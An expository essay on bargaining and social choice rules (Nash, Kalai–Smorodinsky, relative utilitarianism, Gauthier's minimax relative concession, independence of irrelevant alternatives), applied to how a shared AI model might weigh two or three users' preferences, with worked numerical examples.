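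Ana's weight is 1/(9/14), or about 1.56, and Ben's is 1/0.5 = 2. Ana's weight is therefore 7/9 of Ben's, the ratio at which M, B and every lottery between them have the same weighted sum of utilities. The weights alone give an assistant no reason to choose the lottery with 5/7 on M over M or B, so it needs the Nash product to break the tie.

The weights also explain why units don't matter. If we multiply Ana's utilities by 10, her gain becomes 6.43 and her weight falls to 0.156, so her weighted utility doesn't change. If we add 100 to all of Ben's utilities, his utility for D also rises by 100 and his gain is still 0.5. Policy E, which Ana likes ten times as much as A, tipped the 0–1 sum towards B even though it wasn't on offer. E doesn't affect the product unless the assistant can choose it.

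Nash's own example illustrates the weights with ordinary goods. Bill and Jack have no money and can only barter. In the trade that Nash bargaining chooses, Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife in return for a book, a whip, a ball and a bat. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60.

The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so maximising the plain sum of their utilities would let Bill keep it. Bill would then gain 14 and Jack 4, for a product of 56, compared with 60 if Bill gives it up. If Bill's utility is weighted by 1/12 and Jack's by 1/5, Bill loses 2/12, or about 0.17, by giving up the ball, and Jack gains 0.2. Nash adds that if the two have money, and utility is roughly proportional to it over the amounts involved, they end up with equal profits.

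### Predicting a bargain and judging it

Nash's paper mixes prediction with fairness. He wanted to know what rational people would expect to get, and he described symmetry as equality of bargaining skill, which makes the solution a prediction. But he also wrote of outcomes that the two bargainers might accept as "fair bargains".

Several arguments support the product as a prediction. One comes from a bargaining process that Frederik Zeuthen had already described in 1930. Suppose Ana proposes M and Ben proposes B. Ana would lose 100% of her gain by accepting Ben's proposal, and Ben would lose 70% of his by accepting hers. Ben's percentage loss is smaller, so he concedes, perhaps by offering a lottery with a 60% chance of M and a 40% chance of B, worth 0.54 to Ana and 0.58 to him. Now Ana would lose 40% by accepting the lottery, and Ben would lose 48% by accepting M, so it is her turn to concede.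 The person with the smaller percentage loss is always the one whose proposal has the smaller product. If each concession is large enough to make it the other person's turn, the bidding moves towards the Nash solution.

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) supplemented his axiomatic derivation of the bargaining solution with a second one, which models the negotiation as a game in which each player chooses a strategy separately. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected Utility Maximization*, Nakayama (1988) mentions several later derivations and adds another, based on what each player believes the opponent will do.

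One route Nakayama mentions is a probabilistic model that Anbar and Kalai published in 1978, and we can apply its main idea to our example. Ana and Ben each write down a demand, and they get D if the demands don't fit together. Ana thinks Ben is equally likely to make any demand from 0 to 1. If she demands 0.9, the most he can have is 0.3, so she has a 30% chance of a deal and an expected utility of 0.27. If she demands 0.64, her chance is 50% and her expected utility is 0.32. Her chance of a deal always equals the most Ben can have, so her expected utility is the Nash product, and she maximises it by demanding her Nash share. If Ben reasons the same way, he demands 0.5, and the two demands fit exactly.

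Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, also cite results on sequential bargaining, a line of research the economist Ariel Rubinstein began in 1982. When two people take turns making offers, the equilibrium is the Nash solution if the offers follow each other quickly and both people are equally patient. If one is more patient, that person gets more.

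None of this shows what the assistant should do, because Ana and Ben aren't bargaining. They have handed the decision over, so how well either would have haggled seems irrelevant. A designer who uses the product as an ethical rule needs other reasons for the axioms. Symmetry is easy to defend as impartiality, and scale invariance as a refusal to make comparisons we have no evidence for. The disagreement point is harder to justify, because an arbitrator has no obvious reason to care about what a bargainer could use as a threat.

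### Ranking every outcome

In *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, Kaneko and Nakamura (1979) turned the product into an ethical rule. Their rule is a social welfare function, which ranks all the outcomes, whereas a bargaining solution picks one. They assumed that there is an "origin", an outcome that is among the worst for every person in society, and measured everyone's gain from there. The origin needn't be what would happen if negotiations failed. They then listed criteria that a reasonable ranking should satisfy and proved that the product of these gains satisfies them.

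In our example, D can serve as the origin because no option is worse for either person. The Nash lottery then ranks first, followed by M and then the coin flip between A and B. A, B and D tie for last place with a product of 0. The tie between A and D conflicts with the Strong Pareto condition from Harsanyi's theorem, which makes A better than D because Ana prefers A and Ben is indifferent.

In *Welfarist Control Design*, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid such ties by requiring the benchmark to be strictly worse for everyone than any other feasible outcome. They explain that when we can't compare utilities between people, only dictatorships satisfy Arrow's Pareto and independence conditions. But if the ranking of two outcomes may also depend on one fixed benchmark, the only new possibility is to rank outcomes by a product of gains over that benchmark.

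The benchmark lets us compare each person's gains as ratios, which are the same in any units. Ana's gain from M is 1.8 times her gain from the coin flip, and Ben's is 0.6 times his. Multiplying these ratios gives 1.08, which is more than 1, so M ranks above the coin flip. The product requires only the benchmark, whereas relative utilitarianism requires both a worst and a best outcome for each person.

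In Hall and colleagues' version, the designer can raise each person's gain to a power, and the powers are equal only if the designer wants to treat everyone alike. Suppose Ana speaks for two people and Ben for one. The assistant might then maximise Ana's gain squared times Ben's gain. It would choose M with a probability of about 95%, giving Ana a utility of 0.86 and Ben 0.33.

Hall and colleagues recommend maximising the product of gains to engineers who know how each user's costs vary but can't compare them across users. One of their examples is a power grid that can't take all the electricity from people's solar panels. Suppose one household can supply 10 kilowatts, another can supply 2, and the grid has room for 8. Minimising the total cut doesn't determine how to share it, because every way of filling the 8 kilowatts ties, just as every split of the dollar did. Cutting both households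 by 2 kilowatts would leave the smaller one supplying nothing. If we measure gains from a benchmark of zero supply, the product is highest when the smaller household supplies its full 2 kilowatts and the larger supplies 6.

### A scale on which two moral views agree

Elokda and colleagues consider it misleading to describe the product as a compromise between efficiency and fairness, as people often do. They argue that trading one against the other requires comparing people's utilities, which the product is meant to avoid. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant connects the product with both ideals more precisely.

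He starts from two ways of choosing for people when you don't know which of them you will be. A utilitarian maximises average utility, while an egalitarian maximises the utility of whoever is worst off. Both need a common scale for different people's utilities. The utilitarian is vulnerable to utility monsters, and the egalitarian is vulnerable to someone whose utilities are always tiny, because raising them slightly can take nearly all the resources.

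On the 0–1 scale, the utilitarian picks M, while the egalitarian picks a lottery with a 62.5% chance of M and a 37.5% chance of B, which gives Ana and Ben about 0.56 each. Garrabrant observes that once we fix a zero point that everyone can do better than, there is always a scale on which the utilitarian and the egalitarian can recommend the same choice. If we also want everyone to end up with equal utility, only one relative scale works, and the choice is the Nash solution.

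The proof uses the same rescaling as Nash's. Multiplying Ana's utilities by 14/9 and Ben's by 2 makes the Nash lottery worth 1 to each of them. No feasible point has a sum above 2, so the utilitarian can't do better than the Nash lottery. The egalitarian can't either, because if both people had more than 1, the sum would exceed 2. On this scale, the utilitarian is indifferent between M, B and the Nash lottery, but the egalitarian strictly prefers the lottery.

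This result is attractive to someone who finds both views appealing and has no scale of her own. But we can't use it to learn how much Ana matters compared with Ben, because we found the scale by first finding the Nash solution. The scale also depends on the available options. If M weren't available, the solution would be the coin flip between A and B, and Ana's weight would rise from 7/9 of Ben's to the same as his, even though her preferences and moral importance hadn't changed. Garrabrant says he has no independent way of choosing the scaling factors, which is why he looks for a rule that doesn't need them.

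### Bargaining strength and need

Amartya Sen has long objected that a rule built to reflect bargaining power can penalise people for being vulnerable. In work on how households divide their income and labour, he points out that a person who would fare worse if bargaining broke down can expect worse terms. This is plausible as a prediction but very odd as an account of justice.

Our example has the same problem. Suppose disagreement would be worse for Ben, at −0.5 instead of 0, and everything else stays the same. The assistant now maximises Ana's utility × (Ben's utility + 0.5). It chooses M for certain, and Ben's utility falls from 0.50 to 0.30 because disagreement would be worse for him.

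Caution has a similar effect. If Ana values every cent of the dollar equally and Ben's utility is the square root of the amount he gets, the Nash solution gives Ana 67 cents and Ben 33. Ben gets more than the 25 cents he got under relative utilitarianism, but still less than half. If he is cautious because he is poor and can't risk leaving with nothing, his need reduces his share.

Maximising the product can also mean ignoring need altogether. Suppose there is one painkiller, Ana has a mild headache and Ben is in agony. If Ana gets the pill with probability p, the product is p(1 − p) multiplied by a constant, and how much the pill would help each of them affects only that constant. The product is therefore highest at p = 1/2, which gives Ana and Ben equal chances of getting the pill. Elokda and colleagues acknowledge that in many one-off problems, maximising the product disregards lasting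 differences between people and allocates resources at random. They prefer to apply it to repeated decisions, where each person's urgent days can count for more than their ordinary ones.

Sen's criticism applies to any rule that uses only people's stated interests, however it combines them. A woman who has learned to put her family first may hardly distinguish her own interests from theirs, and her household may not see her unpaid work as a contribution. Such a rule will then give her a bad deal. Sen would rather look at what people are able to do and be, including how long they live and whether they are well nourished.

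The best reply has two parts. First, an arbitrator can measure gains from a benchmark other than what would happen if people fell out. Nakamura and Kaneko's worst state is bad for everyone whatever their bargaining position, so measuring from there removes the reward for having a better fallback, although finding a benchmark that people can accept is difficult too. Second, if an assistant knows only which gambles Ana and Ben would accept, it can't tell agony from a headache, and tossing a coin for the painkiller is a reasonable response to not knowing who needs it more.

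That reply fails once the assistant does know. If Ben is screaming, a rule that ignores this to avoid comparing people is a bad rule for the case. In Hall and colleagues' design procedure, the engineer likewise decides which comparisons between people the evidence supports before choosing the formula. The product is the right choice when people have equal claims and nobody can verify how their scales compare, and sharing an assistant's time between two healthy adults may well be such a case. Even there, the effect of caution remains, because it comes from the shape of Ben's utility curve and no choice of units can remove it.

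## What does the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution choose?

The Nash solution gives Ana 64% of what her favourite policy is worth to her, and Ben 50% of what his is worth to him. The Kalai–Smorodinsky (KS) solution gives both people the same percentage and makes it as high as possible. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived it from four axioms, three of which Nash had also used. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, also credits Howard Raiffa, who wrote about the rule in 1953.

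The construction has three steps:

1. For each person, find the highest utility she can get from any feasible outcome that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. The list of these utilities is the ideal point. Ana can get 1 from A and Ben can get 1 from B, so their ideal point is (1, 1), which no policy or lottery can deliver.
2. Draw a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point, here from (0, 0) to (1, 1).
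3. Follow the line to the last feasible point.

Ana and Ben have equal utilities everywhere on this line, which leaves the feasible set at a point between M and B. If the assistant chooses M with probability p and B otherwise, Ana's expected utility is 0.9p and Ben's is 1 − 0.7p. These are equal at p = 5/8, where each of them gets 0.5625.

If d is a person's utility at the disagreement point and e is her utility at the ideal point, the KS solution is the best feasible point at which

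(u₁ − d₁) / (e₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (e₂ − d₂)

Each side is the fraction of a person's largest possible gain that she actually gets.

| Rule | Chance of M | Ana | Ben | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarianism | 100% | 0.90 | 0.30 | **1.20** | 0.270 |
| Nash | 71% | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.14 | **0.321** |
| KS | 62.5% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 0.316 |

Switching from the Nash lottery to the KS lottery cuts Ana's gain by an eighth and raises Ben's by an eighth. The product of their gains falls by only 1/64, because 7/8 × 9/8 = 63/64.

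### Where the scale starts

KS and relative utilitarianism both give everyone a scale that ends at 1. Relative utilitarianism starts each person's scale at her worst outcome and adds the scaled utilities, while KS starts it at the disagreement point and makes them equal. In our example D is the worst outcome for both people, so the scales coincide. KS therefore picks the same lottery as an egalitarian would on the 0–1 scale, which fits Pivato's name for the rule, "relative-egalitarian".

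The scales differ if we change the default. Suppose that when Ana and Ben fail to agree, the assistant flips a coin between A and D. Disagreement is now worth 0.5 to Ana and still 0 to Ben. Ana's worst outcome is still worth 0 to her, so relative utilitarianism picks M as before. Under KS, Ana's scale now starts at 0.5. Ben's best possible utility drops to 0.61, because Ana would reject anything worth less than 0.5 to her. The KS solution gives Ana 0.81 and Ben 0.37, which is 61% of the largest possible gain for each of them.

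Kıbrıs mentions a variant that Kalai and Robert Rosenthal published in 1978, in which the ideal point is calculated using even outcomes that someone would reject. Ben's best utility then stays at 1, and the solution gives Ana 0.72 and Ben 0.44. A designer using KS therefore has to choose both the disagreement point and the outcomes used to calculate the ideal point.

We can also start each person's scale at the disagreement point and add the scaled utilities, as Peitler (2024) defends in *Rational Bargaining*. In our example this picks M under either default, so the choice between adding and equalising matters more than where the scale starts.

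### Why new options should not hurt

Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing from a different set of policies. One is worth 1 to Ana and 0 to Ben, another is worth 0 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and a compromise is worth 0.75 to each. Disagreement is worth 0 to both. Let S be the feasible set these outcomes produce. Nash and KS both choose the compromise.

Now the assistant discovers a policy F, worth 1 to Ana and 0.7 to Ben. The new feasible set, T, contains all of S. The old compromise is no longer Pareto optimal, because a lottery with a 75% chance of F and a 25% chance of Ben's favourite gives Ana 0.75 and Ben 0.775.

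| Rule | Choice from S (Ana, Ben) | Choice from T (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.75, 0.75) | (1, 0.70) |
| Relative utilitarianism | (0.75, 0.75) | (1, 0.70) |
| KS | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.77, 0.77) |

*Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems* (2015), a blog post that summarises the 1975 paper, uses these two sets to show a flaw in Nash's rule. Whatever utility Ana demands, Ben can get at least as much in T as in S, and usually more. For example, if she demands 0.9, the most he can get rises from 0.3 in S to 0.73 in T. Ben therefore has good reason to ask for more in T, but the Nash solution gives him less.

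The monotonicity axiom rules this out. It requires that nobody end up worse off when the feasible set grows and the ideal point stays the same. Kalai and Smorodinsky's own version is somewhat stronger, because it forbids making a person worse off whenever the set grows without changing the *other* person's best possible utility. Kıbrıs notes that the weaker version is enough to derive the rule, as Roth showed in 1979.

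Under the Nash solution, Ben loses 0.05 so that Ana can gain 0.25, which many people would call a reasonable sacrifice. KS avoids this loss by mixing F with Ben's favourite, which gives Ana 0.23 less than F would and Ben only 0.07 more. Incentives are a better argument for monotonicity than Ben's loss. If Ben had thought of F himself, he would do better under the Nash solution by keeping quiet about it. A rule for people who live or work together should not punish someone for finding a new option.

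KS gives this protection only if the ideal point doesn't change. A new option that raises one person's best possible utility can make the other worse off, as happens when two dollars lie on the ground and only one of the two people could collect both. Kalai proved in 1977 that a rule can protect everyone against every enlargement if it gives people equal gains instead of equal fractions of their best possible gains. But equal gains require a common scale, and finding one was the original problem.

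### The proof

The KS solution is the only rule for two people that satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and monotonicity. Demuynck (2026), in *Bargaining Solutions*, gives a proof that we can follow with Ana and Ben's original policies:

1. Rescale so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). Ana and Ben's utilities already have this form.
2. Let K be the KS point, (0.5625, 0.5625). Consider the smaller set with corners D, A, K and B. It looks the same if Ana and Ben swap places, so symmetry requires equal gains, and Pareto optimality then requires K.
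3. Bring back the rest of the feasible set, including M. The ideal point is still (1, 1), so by monotonicity neither person can end up with less than at K.
4. K is Pareto optimal in the full set, so no other feasible point gives both people at least 0.5625. The rule must therefore choose K.
5. Undo any rescaling from step 1. By scale invariance, the solution moves with the utilities.

Nash's proof runs in the opposite direction, removing options from a larger symmetric set instead of adding them to a smaller one.

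Step 2 requires the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) to be feasible. If Ana's favourite policy also gave Ben something, (1, 0) might not be feasible. Demuynck therefore first adds to the feasible set every outcome that people could reach by throwing utility away. This changes neither the ideal point nor the set of Pareto optimal outcomes, so the answer stays the same.

### Three or more people

Suppose Cara moves in with Ana and Ben, and the assistant has two new policies, P and Q. P is worth 1 to Ana and Ben and 0 to Cara. Q is worth 1 to Ben and Cara and 0 to Ana. D is worth 0 to everyone. This set of utilities comes from *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* (Driesen, 2016).

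Each person's best possible utility is 1, so KS gives all three the same utility, as high as possible. Ana's and Cara's utilities never add up to more than 1, so that utility is 0.5. But a coin flip between P and Q gives Ana and Cara 0.5 each and gives Ben 1. To reach the KS point, the assistant would have to deliberately lower Ben's utility from 1 to 0.5, which benefits no one. If it can't do that, the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) leaves the feasible set immediately, and all three get nothing. Driesen credits Roth (1979) with discovering that KS can fail Pareto optimality in this way.

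With three people, no rule can always satisfy both Pareto optimality and monotonicity. Let R be a third policy, worth 1 to Ana and Cara and 0 to Ben. With only P and Q available, Pareto optimality guarantees Ben 1. With only P and R, it guarantees Ana 1, and with only Q and R, it guarantees Cara 1. The ideal point is (1, 1, 1) in each case and stays there when all three policies are available, so monotonicity requires that each person still get 1. But every policy gives the three people a total utility of 2, so no lottery over the policies can give them 1 each.

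Haruo Imai's repair, from 1983, keeps Pareto optimality. Driesen describes it as a procedure:

1. Raise everyone's fraction of their largest possible gain at the same rate until nobody else's fraction can rise without someone's falling, or until at least one person is stuck.
2. Fix the utilities of everyone who is stuck.
3. Keep raising the others together, and repeat until everyone is stuck.

With P and Q, all three people rise to 0.5. Ana and Cara stop there, and Ben continues alone to 1. The result is the coin flip between P and Q, which is also the Nash solution. Economists call the method lexicographic because it gives priority to the worst-off person, then to the next worst-off, and so on, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second.

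Imai proved that this is the only rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, scale invariance, anonymity, a weaker monotonicity axiom and a weaker version of IIA. His monotonicity axiom protects Ben only if the new options leave the combinations available to Ana and Cara unchanged. Adding R lets Ana and Cara both have 1, which they couldn't before, so the axiom allows Ben to lose. He falls from 1 to 2/3 because the assistant now chooses each policy with equal probability. Under the weaker version of IIA, removing unchosen options must leave the choice unchanged only if the ideal point stays the same.

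The KS solution doesn't depend on how many people share each set of preferences. Suppose a hundred people share Ana's preferences over the original policies and one person has Ben's. The KS solution is still M with probability 5/8, and all 101 people get 0.5625. Relative utilitarianism picks A, which gives the hundred everything and Ben nothing. The Nash solution gives each of the hundred about 0.99 and Ben about 0.03. KS is therefore the best of the three rules for a lone dissenter, but under it each of the others loses nearly half of what they could have had. It is hard to see why a hundred people should accept that loss when choosing a restaurant, though they might if the choice could ruin the dissenter's life.

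A designer can give people different weights by letting some fractions rise faster than others. If Ana speaks for two people and her fraction rises twice as fast as Ben's, hers ends at 0.78 and his at 0.39. The designer has to choose these weights because the axioms don't determine them.

### Gauthier's argument from concessions

The philosopher David Gauthier gave the best-known moral argument for the rule in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to derive morality from what rational people would agree to for their own benefit, so he needed an account of the terms they would accept.

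In Gauthier's account, each person begins by claiming as much as she could get without driving the others away. Ana claims 1 and Ben claims 1. They can't both have this, so they must make concessions, which Gauthier measures as a fraction of what each person stands to gain:

relative concession = (claim − outcome) / (claim − starting point)

Gauthier's principle of minimax relative concession selects the outcome at which the largest relative concession is as small as possible. A person's relative concession is 1 minus the fraction she gets of her largest possible gain, so when two people's concessions are equal, their fractions are too. Under M, Ana concedes 10% and Ben 70%. In the Nash lottery, she concedes 36% and he concedes 50%. For Ana and Ben, the principle selects the KS lottery, where each concedes 43.75%.

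His reason is that the bargainers are equally rational. If Ana wouldn't concede 70% herself, she can't expect Ben to do so when an agreement with smaller concessions is available. This is an appealing standard of fairness because each person can compare her own sacrifice with everyone else's without knowing whose utilities are "really" larger.

It is less convincing as a claim about rational bargaining. In Zeuthen's process, people also compare proportional losses, but they do so between the latest proposals and end up at the Nash solution. Gauthier compares each outcome with people's opening claims. A self-interested bargainer has no obvious reason to base what she accepts later on an opening claim that nobody expected to succeed.

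A more serious moral objection is that the result depends on the starting point. Suppose again that disagreement is worth −0.5 to Ben instead of 0. The KS solution then gives Ana 0.66 and Ben 0.49, so Ben loses 0.07 because he has more to fear from a breakdown. He loses less than under the Nash solution, where he fell from 0.50 to 0.30, but for the same reason. If Ana had made disagreement worse for Ben by threatening him, equal concessions would reward her for the threat.

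Gauthier replied that a fair bargain can't start from positions that people have forced on each other. He adapted a condition from John Locke's theory of property, so that nobody may bring into the bargain an advantage she gained by making others worse off. If Ana's threat lowered Ben's disagreement utility, we reset it to 0, and he gets 0.56 again. Gauthier also argued that rationality requires this condition, because people who accepted terms under coercion have no reason to keep to them once the coercion ends.

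The reply deals with threats but doesn't correct for bad luck. If disagreement is worse for Ben because he is ill, Ana hasn't taken advantage of him, so the reply doesn't help him and he still gets the smaller share. The reply also requires someone to judge who has wronged whom before applying the formula, and that judgement settles much of the moral question.

Equal concessions can also produce unequal shares. When Ana divides the dollar with a cautious Ben, whose utility is the square root of his amount, KS gives her 62 cents and him 38. Each has a utility of 0.62, so their relative concessions are equal. Ben gets more than the 33 cents he would get under the Nash solution or the 25 under relative utilitarianism. His caution still leaves him with less than half. Kıbrıs cites a general result from 1981 that in two-person bargaining, under both the Nash and KS solutions, a person gains when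 the other becomes more risk averse.

### A point without a score

The Nash product gives every outcome a score, so an assistant that can't find the best outcome can still look for a better one. The KS construction only identifies a single point, but we can add a score to it. We divide each person's gain by their largest possible gain, and the smallest of these fractions is the outcome's score. Kıbrıs defines the KS rule as maximising this score, and for Ana and Ben the KS lottery scores highest.

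But it is a poor score for comparing other outcomes. The Nash lottery and the coin flip between A and B both score 0.5, although the Nash lottery is better for Ana and just as good for Ben. With Cara in the house, the coin flip between P and Q ties with the outcome that needlessly halves Ben's utility. Imai's procedure breaks such ties by looking at the next smallest fraction, but it gives an ordering of outcomes, not a single number. The assistant also has to find each person's best possible outcome before it can score anything. A thousand users require a thousand searches, and an error in one changes that user's scale.

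Peitler argues that an arbitrator who obeys expected utility theory never benefits from randomising, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can require it. Without lotteries, the assistant chooses M, whose smallest fraction, 0.3, is the highest among A, M, B and D. With lotteries, it mixes M with B instead. The Nash solution also violates Peitler's principle, while Peitler's rule of adding scaled gains picks M with or without lotteries.

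According to Peitler, coin flips seem fair because people may like being part of an open draw, an indifferent arbitrator needs some way to break a tie, and a coin stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. None of these reasons would lead an unbiased arbitrator to prefer a secret coin flip to both of its outcomes.

This objection is strong if the assistant chooses only once. But Ana and Ben share the assistant every day, and it could follow M on five days out of eight and B on the other three. If they value each day separately, this timetable gives them the same utilities as the KS lottery without any gamble. Few people would call taking turns irrational, even though an assistant that prefers this timetable to following M every day still violates Harsanyi's assumptions. Strong Pareto requires it to treat the timetable and the lottery as equally good.

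## Should outcomes that nobody will choose change how much a person counts?

The Kalai–Smorodinsky (KS) lottery mixes M and B and gives no chance to A, Ana's favourite policy. Yet if the assistant deletes A from its list, the lottery changes. Ana's best possible utility falls from 1 to 0.9, so the same utility is now a larger fraction of her best, and the assistant has to give her less to keep her fraction equal to Ben's. The chance of M drops from 62.5% to 58.8%, which lowers Ana's utility from 0.56 to 0.53 and raises Ben's from 0.56 to 0.59.

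The Nash lottery doesn't change, because Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) axiom requires the choice to stay the same when only unchosen options disappear. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced that axiom with monotonicity, and *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* points out that no rule satisfying Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance can satisfy both.

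Deleting A has a small effect because Ana likes M nearly as much. Other unchosen options can move the result a long way.

### Two dollars on the ground

Alignment researchers have discussed a case in which two dollars lie on the ground. Ana will walk past one and can pick it up. Ben will walk past the other, and if Ana leaves the first, he can pick that up too. Both value every cent equally, and we first assume that if they fail to agree, neither gets anything.

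The most Ana can get is $1 and the most Ben can get is $2. KS gives them both the highest equal fraction of their maximum, which is two thirds, so Ana gets 67 cents and Ben gets $1.33. They can get these amounts on average if Ana leaves her dollar for Ben with probability 1/3. The Nash solution gives them $1 each, because the product of two amounts that add up to $2 is highest when they are equal.

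Now suppose Ben can't take Ana's dollar. The most each person can get is $1, and they can both get it, so KS gives them $1 each. Ben's ability to take Ana's dollar therefore costs her 33 cents under KS.

This comparison doesn't break IIA, because the outcome KS picks uses Ben's new option. To see KS break it, suppose that Ana can also take both dollars. The problem is then symmetric, and KS gives each person $1. If we remove Ana's ability to take Ben's dollar, the even split is still available, so IIA requires it again. But KS cuts Ana's share to 67 cents.

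| Who can take both dollars? | Nash (Ana, Ben) | KS (Ana, Ben) | Relative utilitarianism (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1, $1 | $1, $1 | $1, $1 |
| Only Ben | $1, $1 | $0.67, $1.33 | $1, $1 |
| Either of them | $1, $1 | $1, $1 | any split of the $2 |

Relative utilitarianism also breaks IIA, but in the opposite direction from KS. When either person can take both dollars, every split has the same total. When only Ben can take both, his range is twice as wide as Ana's, so each of his dollars counts half as much as hers. An even split then scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and letting Ben take everything scores 1. Having a better best outcome than Ana entitles Ben to more money under KS but makes each of his dollars count for less under relative utilitarianism, even though neither person's desire for a dollar has changed.

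A defender of KS could reply that we chose the wrong disagreement point. Ana can secure $1 by picking up her own dollar, whatever Ben does, and Ben can do the same. If we start from ($1, $1), neither can gain unless the other loses, so KS and Nash both leave them with $1 each. Ben's option of taking both dollars no longer raises his best possible gain, because it would leave Ana with less than she can secure alone. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* lists the general form of this as an axiom, under which a solution may depend only on outcomes that nobody finds worse than disagreement.

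I accept this reply for two people walking down a street, but it relies on a fact that the original numbers didn't include. Suppose instead that Ben walks past both dollars first, and Ana can get one only if he leaves it for her. The possible pairs of amounts are the same as before, but Ana can now secure $0 alone and Ben can secure $2, so both rules let Ben keep everything. Ben would now be giving Ana one of his dollars, whereas before he would have been taking hers. Whether his unchosen option should count seems to depend on that difference, which someone has to include when setting the disagreement point.

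For a shared assistant, it's even less clear what each person could secure alone, because neither has any separate action to take. One proposal is to let a randomly chosen person choose the outcome if talks fail. In the original two-dollar case, Ana would then get an average of 50 cents and Ben an average of $1.50. They can't both improve on this, so Ana ends up with less than she got under KS from (0, 0).

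### An outcome that nobody wants

An unchosen option can also matter because it is terrible. Suppose we add an outcome W to the assistant's list, worth −9 to Ana and 0 to Ben. Ana is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of W. Ben finds W exactly as bad as A or D. Nobody prefers W to anything else on the list.

Under relative utilitarianism, W changes Ana's scale. Her utilities ran from 0 to 1 and now run from −9 to 1, so we add 9 to each and divide by 10. Ben's scale stays the same.

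| Outcome | Ana, rescaled | Ben | Sum with W | Sum without W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| M | 0.99 | 0.3 | 1.29 | **1.2** |
| B | 0.90 | 1 | **1.90** | 1.0 |
| D | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The assistant switches from M to B, Ana's least favourite of the three policies, because a fourth policy, W, would have been terrible for her. Her weight has dropped to a tenth of Ben's, and M beats B only if her weight is more than 7/9 of his. A much less harmful W would have the same effect, since any value below about −0.29 for Ana is enough. An assistant that drafts its own list of candidate policies could accidentally cause this by including one bad idea.

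The Nash and KS lotteries stay the same. Both rules measure gains from D, and W gives nobody a gain or a higher best possible utility. The lotteries would change only if W replaced D as the disagreement point, for instance because Ben used W as a threat.

### The case for ignoring unchosen options

The simplest argument for IIA is consistency. If M is the best compromise when W is available, it is hard to see why removing W should change that, or why adding W should change the best compromise when W itself won't be chosen. If the outcome did depend on W, a designer explaining to Ana why she got B would have to cite an option the assistant was never going to choose.

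Inconsistency can also cost money. Suppose Ana and Ben pay a small fee whenever the assistant changes its policy. Without W on the list, the assistant prefers M and switches from B to M. If someone adds W, it switches back to B, and if W is then removed, it switches to M again. Each time W is added and removed, Ana and Ben pay two fees and end up with the same policy.

This argument is a reason not to recalculate the scales whenever the list changes, because the recalculation leads to the fees. If the assistant fixed Ana's and Ben's scales once, it could not be exploited this way, even if it counted W when fixing them. With W counted, it would choose B every time, which is consistent but no better for Ana. The objection to counting W at all therefore needs a different basis.

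A better reason is that some options contribute nothing to what people can achieve together. A commenter on *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a post about bargaining, imagines that Alice and Bob each have, by luck, a way to turn tokens into money. Alice's method yields pennies and Bob's yields a billion dollars. The commenter calls Alice's method a "red herring" that any rational group should ignore, and divides the billion evenly because both people are needed to produce it.

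This reasoning fits W perfectly. It also fits the first story about the two dollars, where Ben's ability to take Ana's dollar moves money around without creating any. It fits the second story less well, because if Ben has found both dollars, his option of keeping them is the reason he has anything to give away.

IIA also needs a disagreement point, as commenters explain under the LessWrong post *no independence of irrelevant alternatives*. To see why, suppose there is no disagreement point, the assistant may choose only among A, B and lotteries between them, and shifting or stretching anyone's utilities makes no difference to the choice.

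1. The options look the same if Ana and Ben swap places, so symmetry requires a coin flip between A and B, worth 0.5 to each.
2. Remove every lottery that gives A less than a 50% chance. The coin flip is still available, so IIA requires it again.
3. The remaining pairs run from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). Subtract 0.5 from Ana's utilities and double both people's. The pairs now run from (1, 0) to (0, 1), as they did at the start.
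4. Symmetry therefore requires the midpoint of the remaining options, which is A with a probability of 75%. This contradicts step 2.

With D at (0, 0), the contradiction disappears. The shift in step 3 moves D to (−1, 0), so the smaller problem no longer matches the original, and symmetry doesn't apply to it. A planner who has a list of policies but no default has no such reference point for the utilities. Dhillon likewise finds that, under her axioms for relative utilitarianism, a planner's problem differs from a bargaining problem only in lacking a disagreement point.

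Nash also left out preferences over unavailable options, because he described the options only as pairs of utilities. De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, restated the axioms for actual goods and lotteries. He found that they single out Nash's solution only if we also require that the choice not depend on people's preferences over unavailable options. The corresponding result for KS holds only when people may bargain over more than one good.

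### The case for letting them count

The main argument against independence is that we can't see how strongly people feel without looking at other options. Dhillon and Mertens made this argument against Arrow's condition, and their abstract opens with a passage in which Arrow concedes that independence "must be violated" if comparisons between people have to come from their preferences.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, illustrate this with an example from Pearce. Someone must choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four prefer x and one prefers y. If this is all we know, x seems the better choice. Then we learn that the four get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has a fatal illness and will be cured under y but die a terrible death under x.

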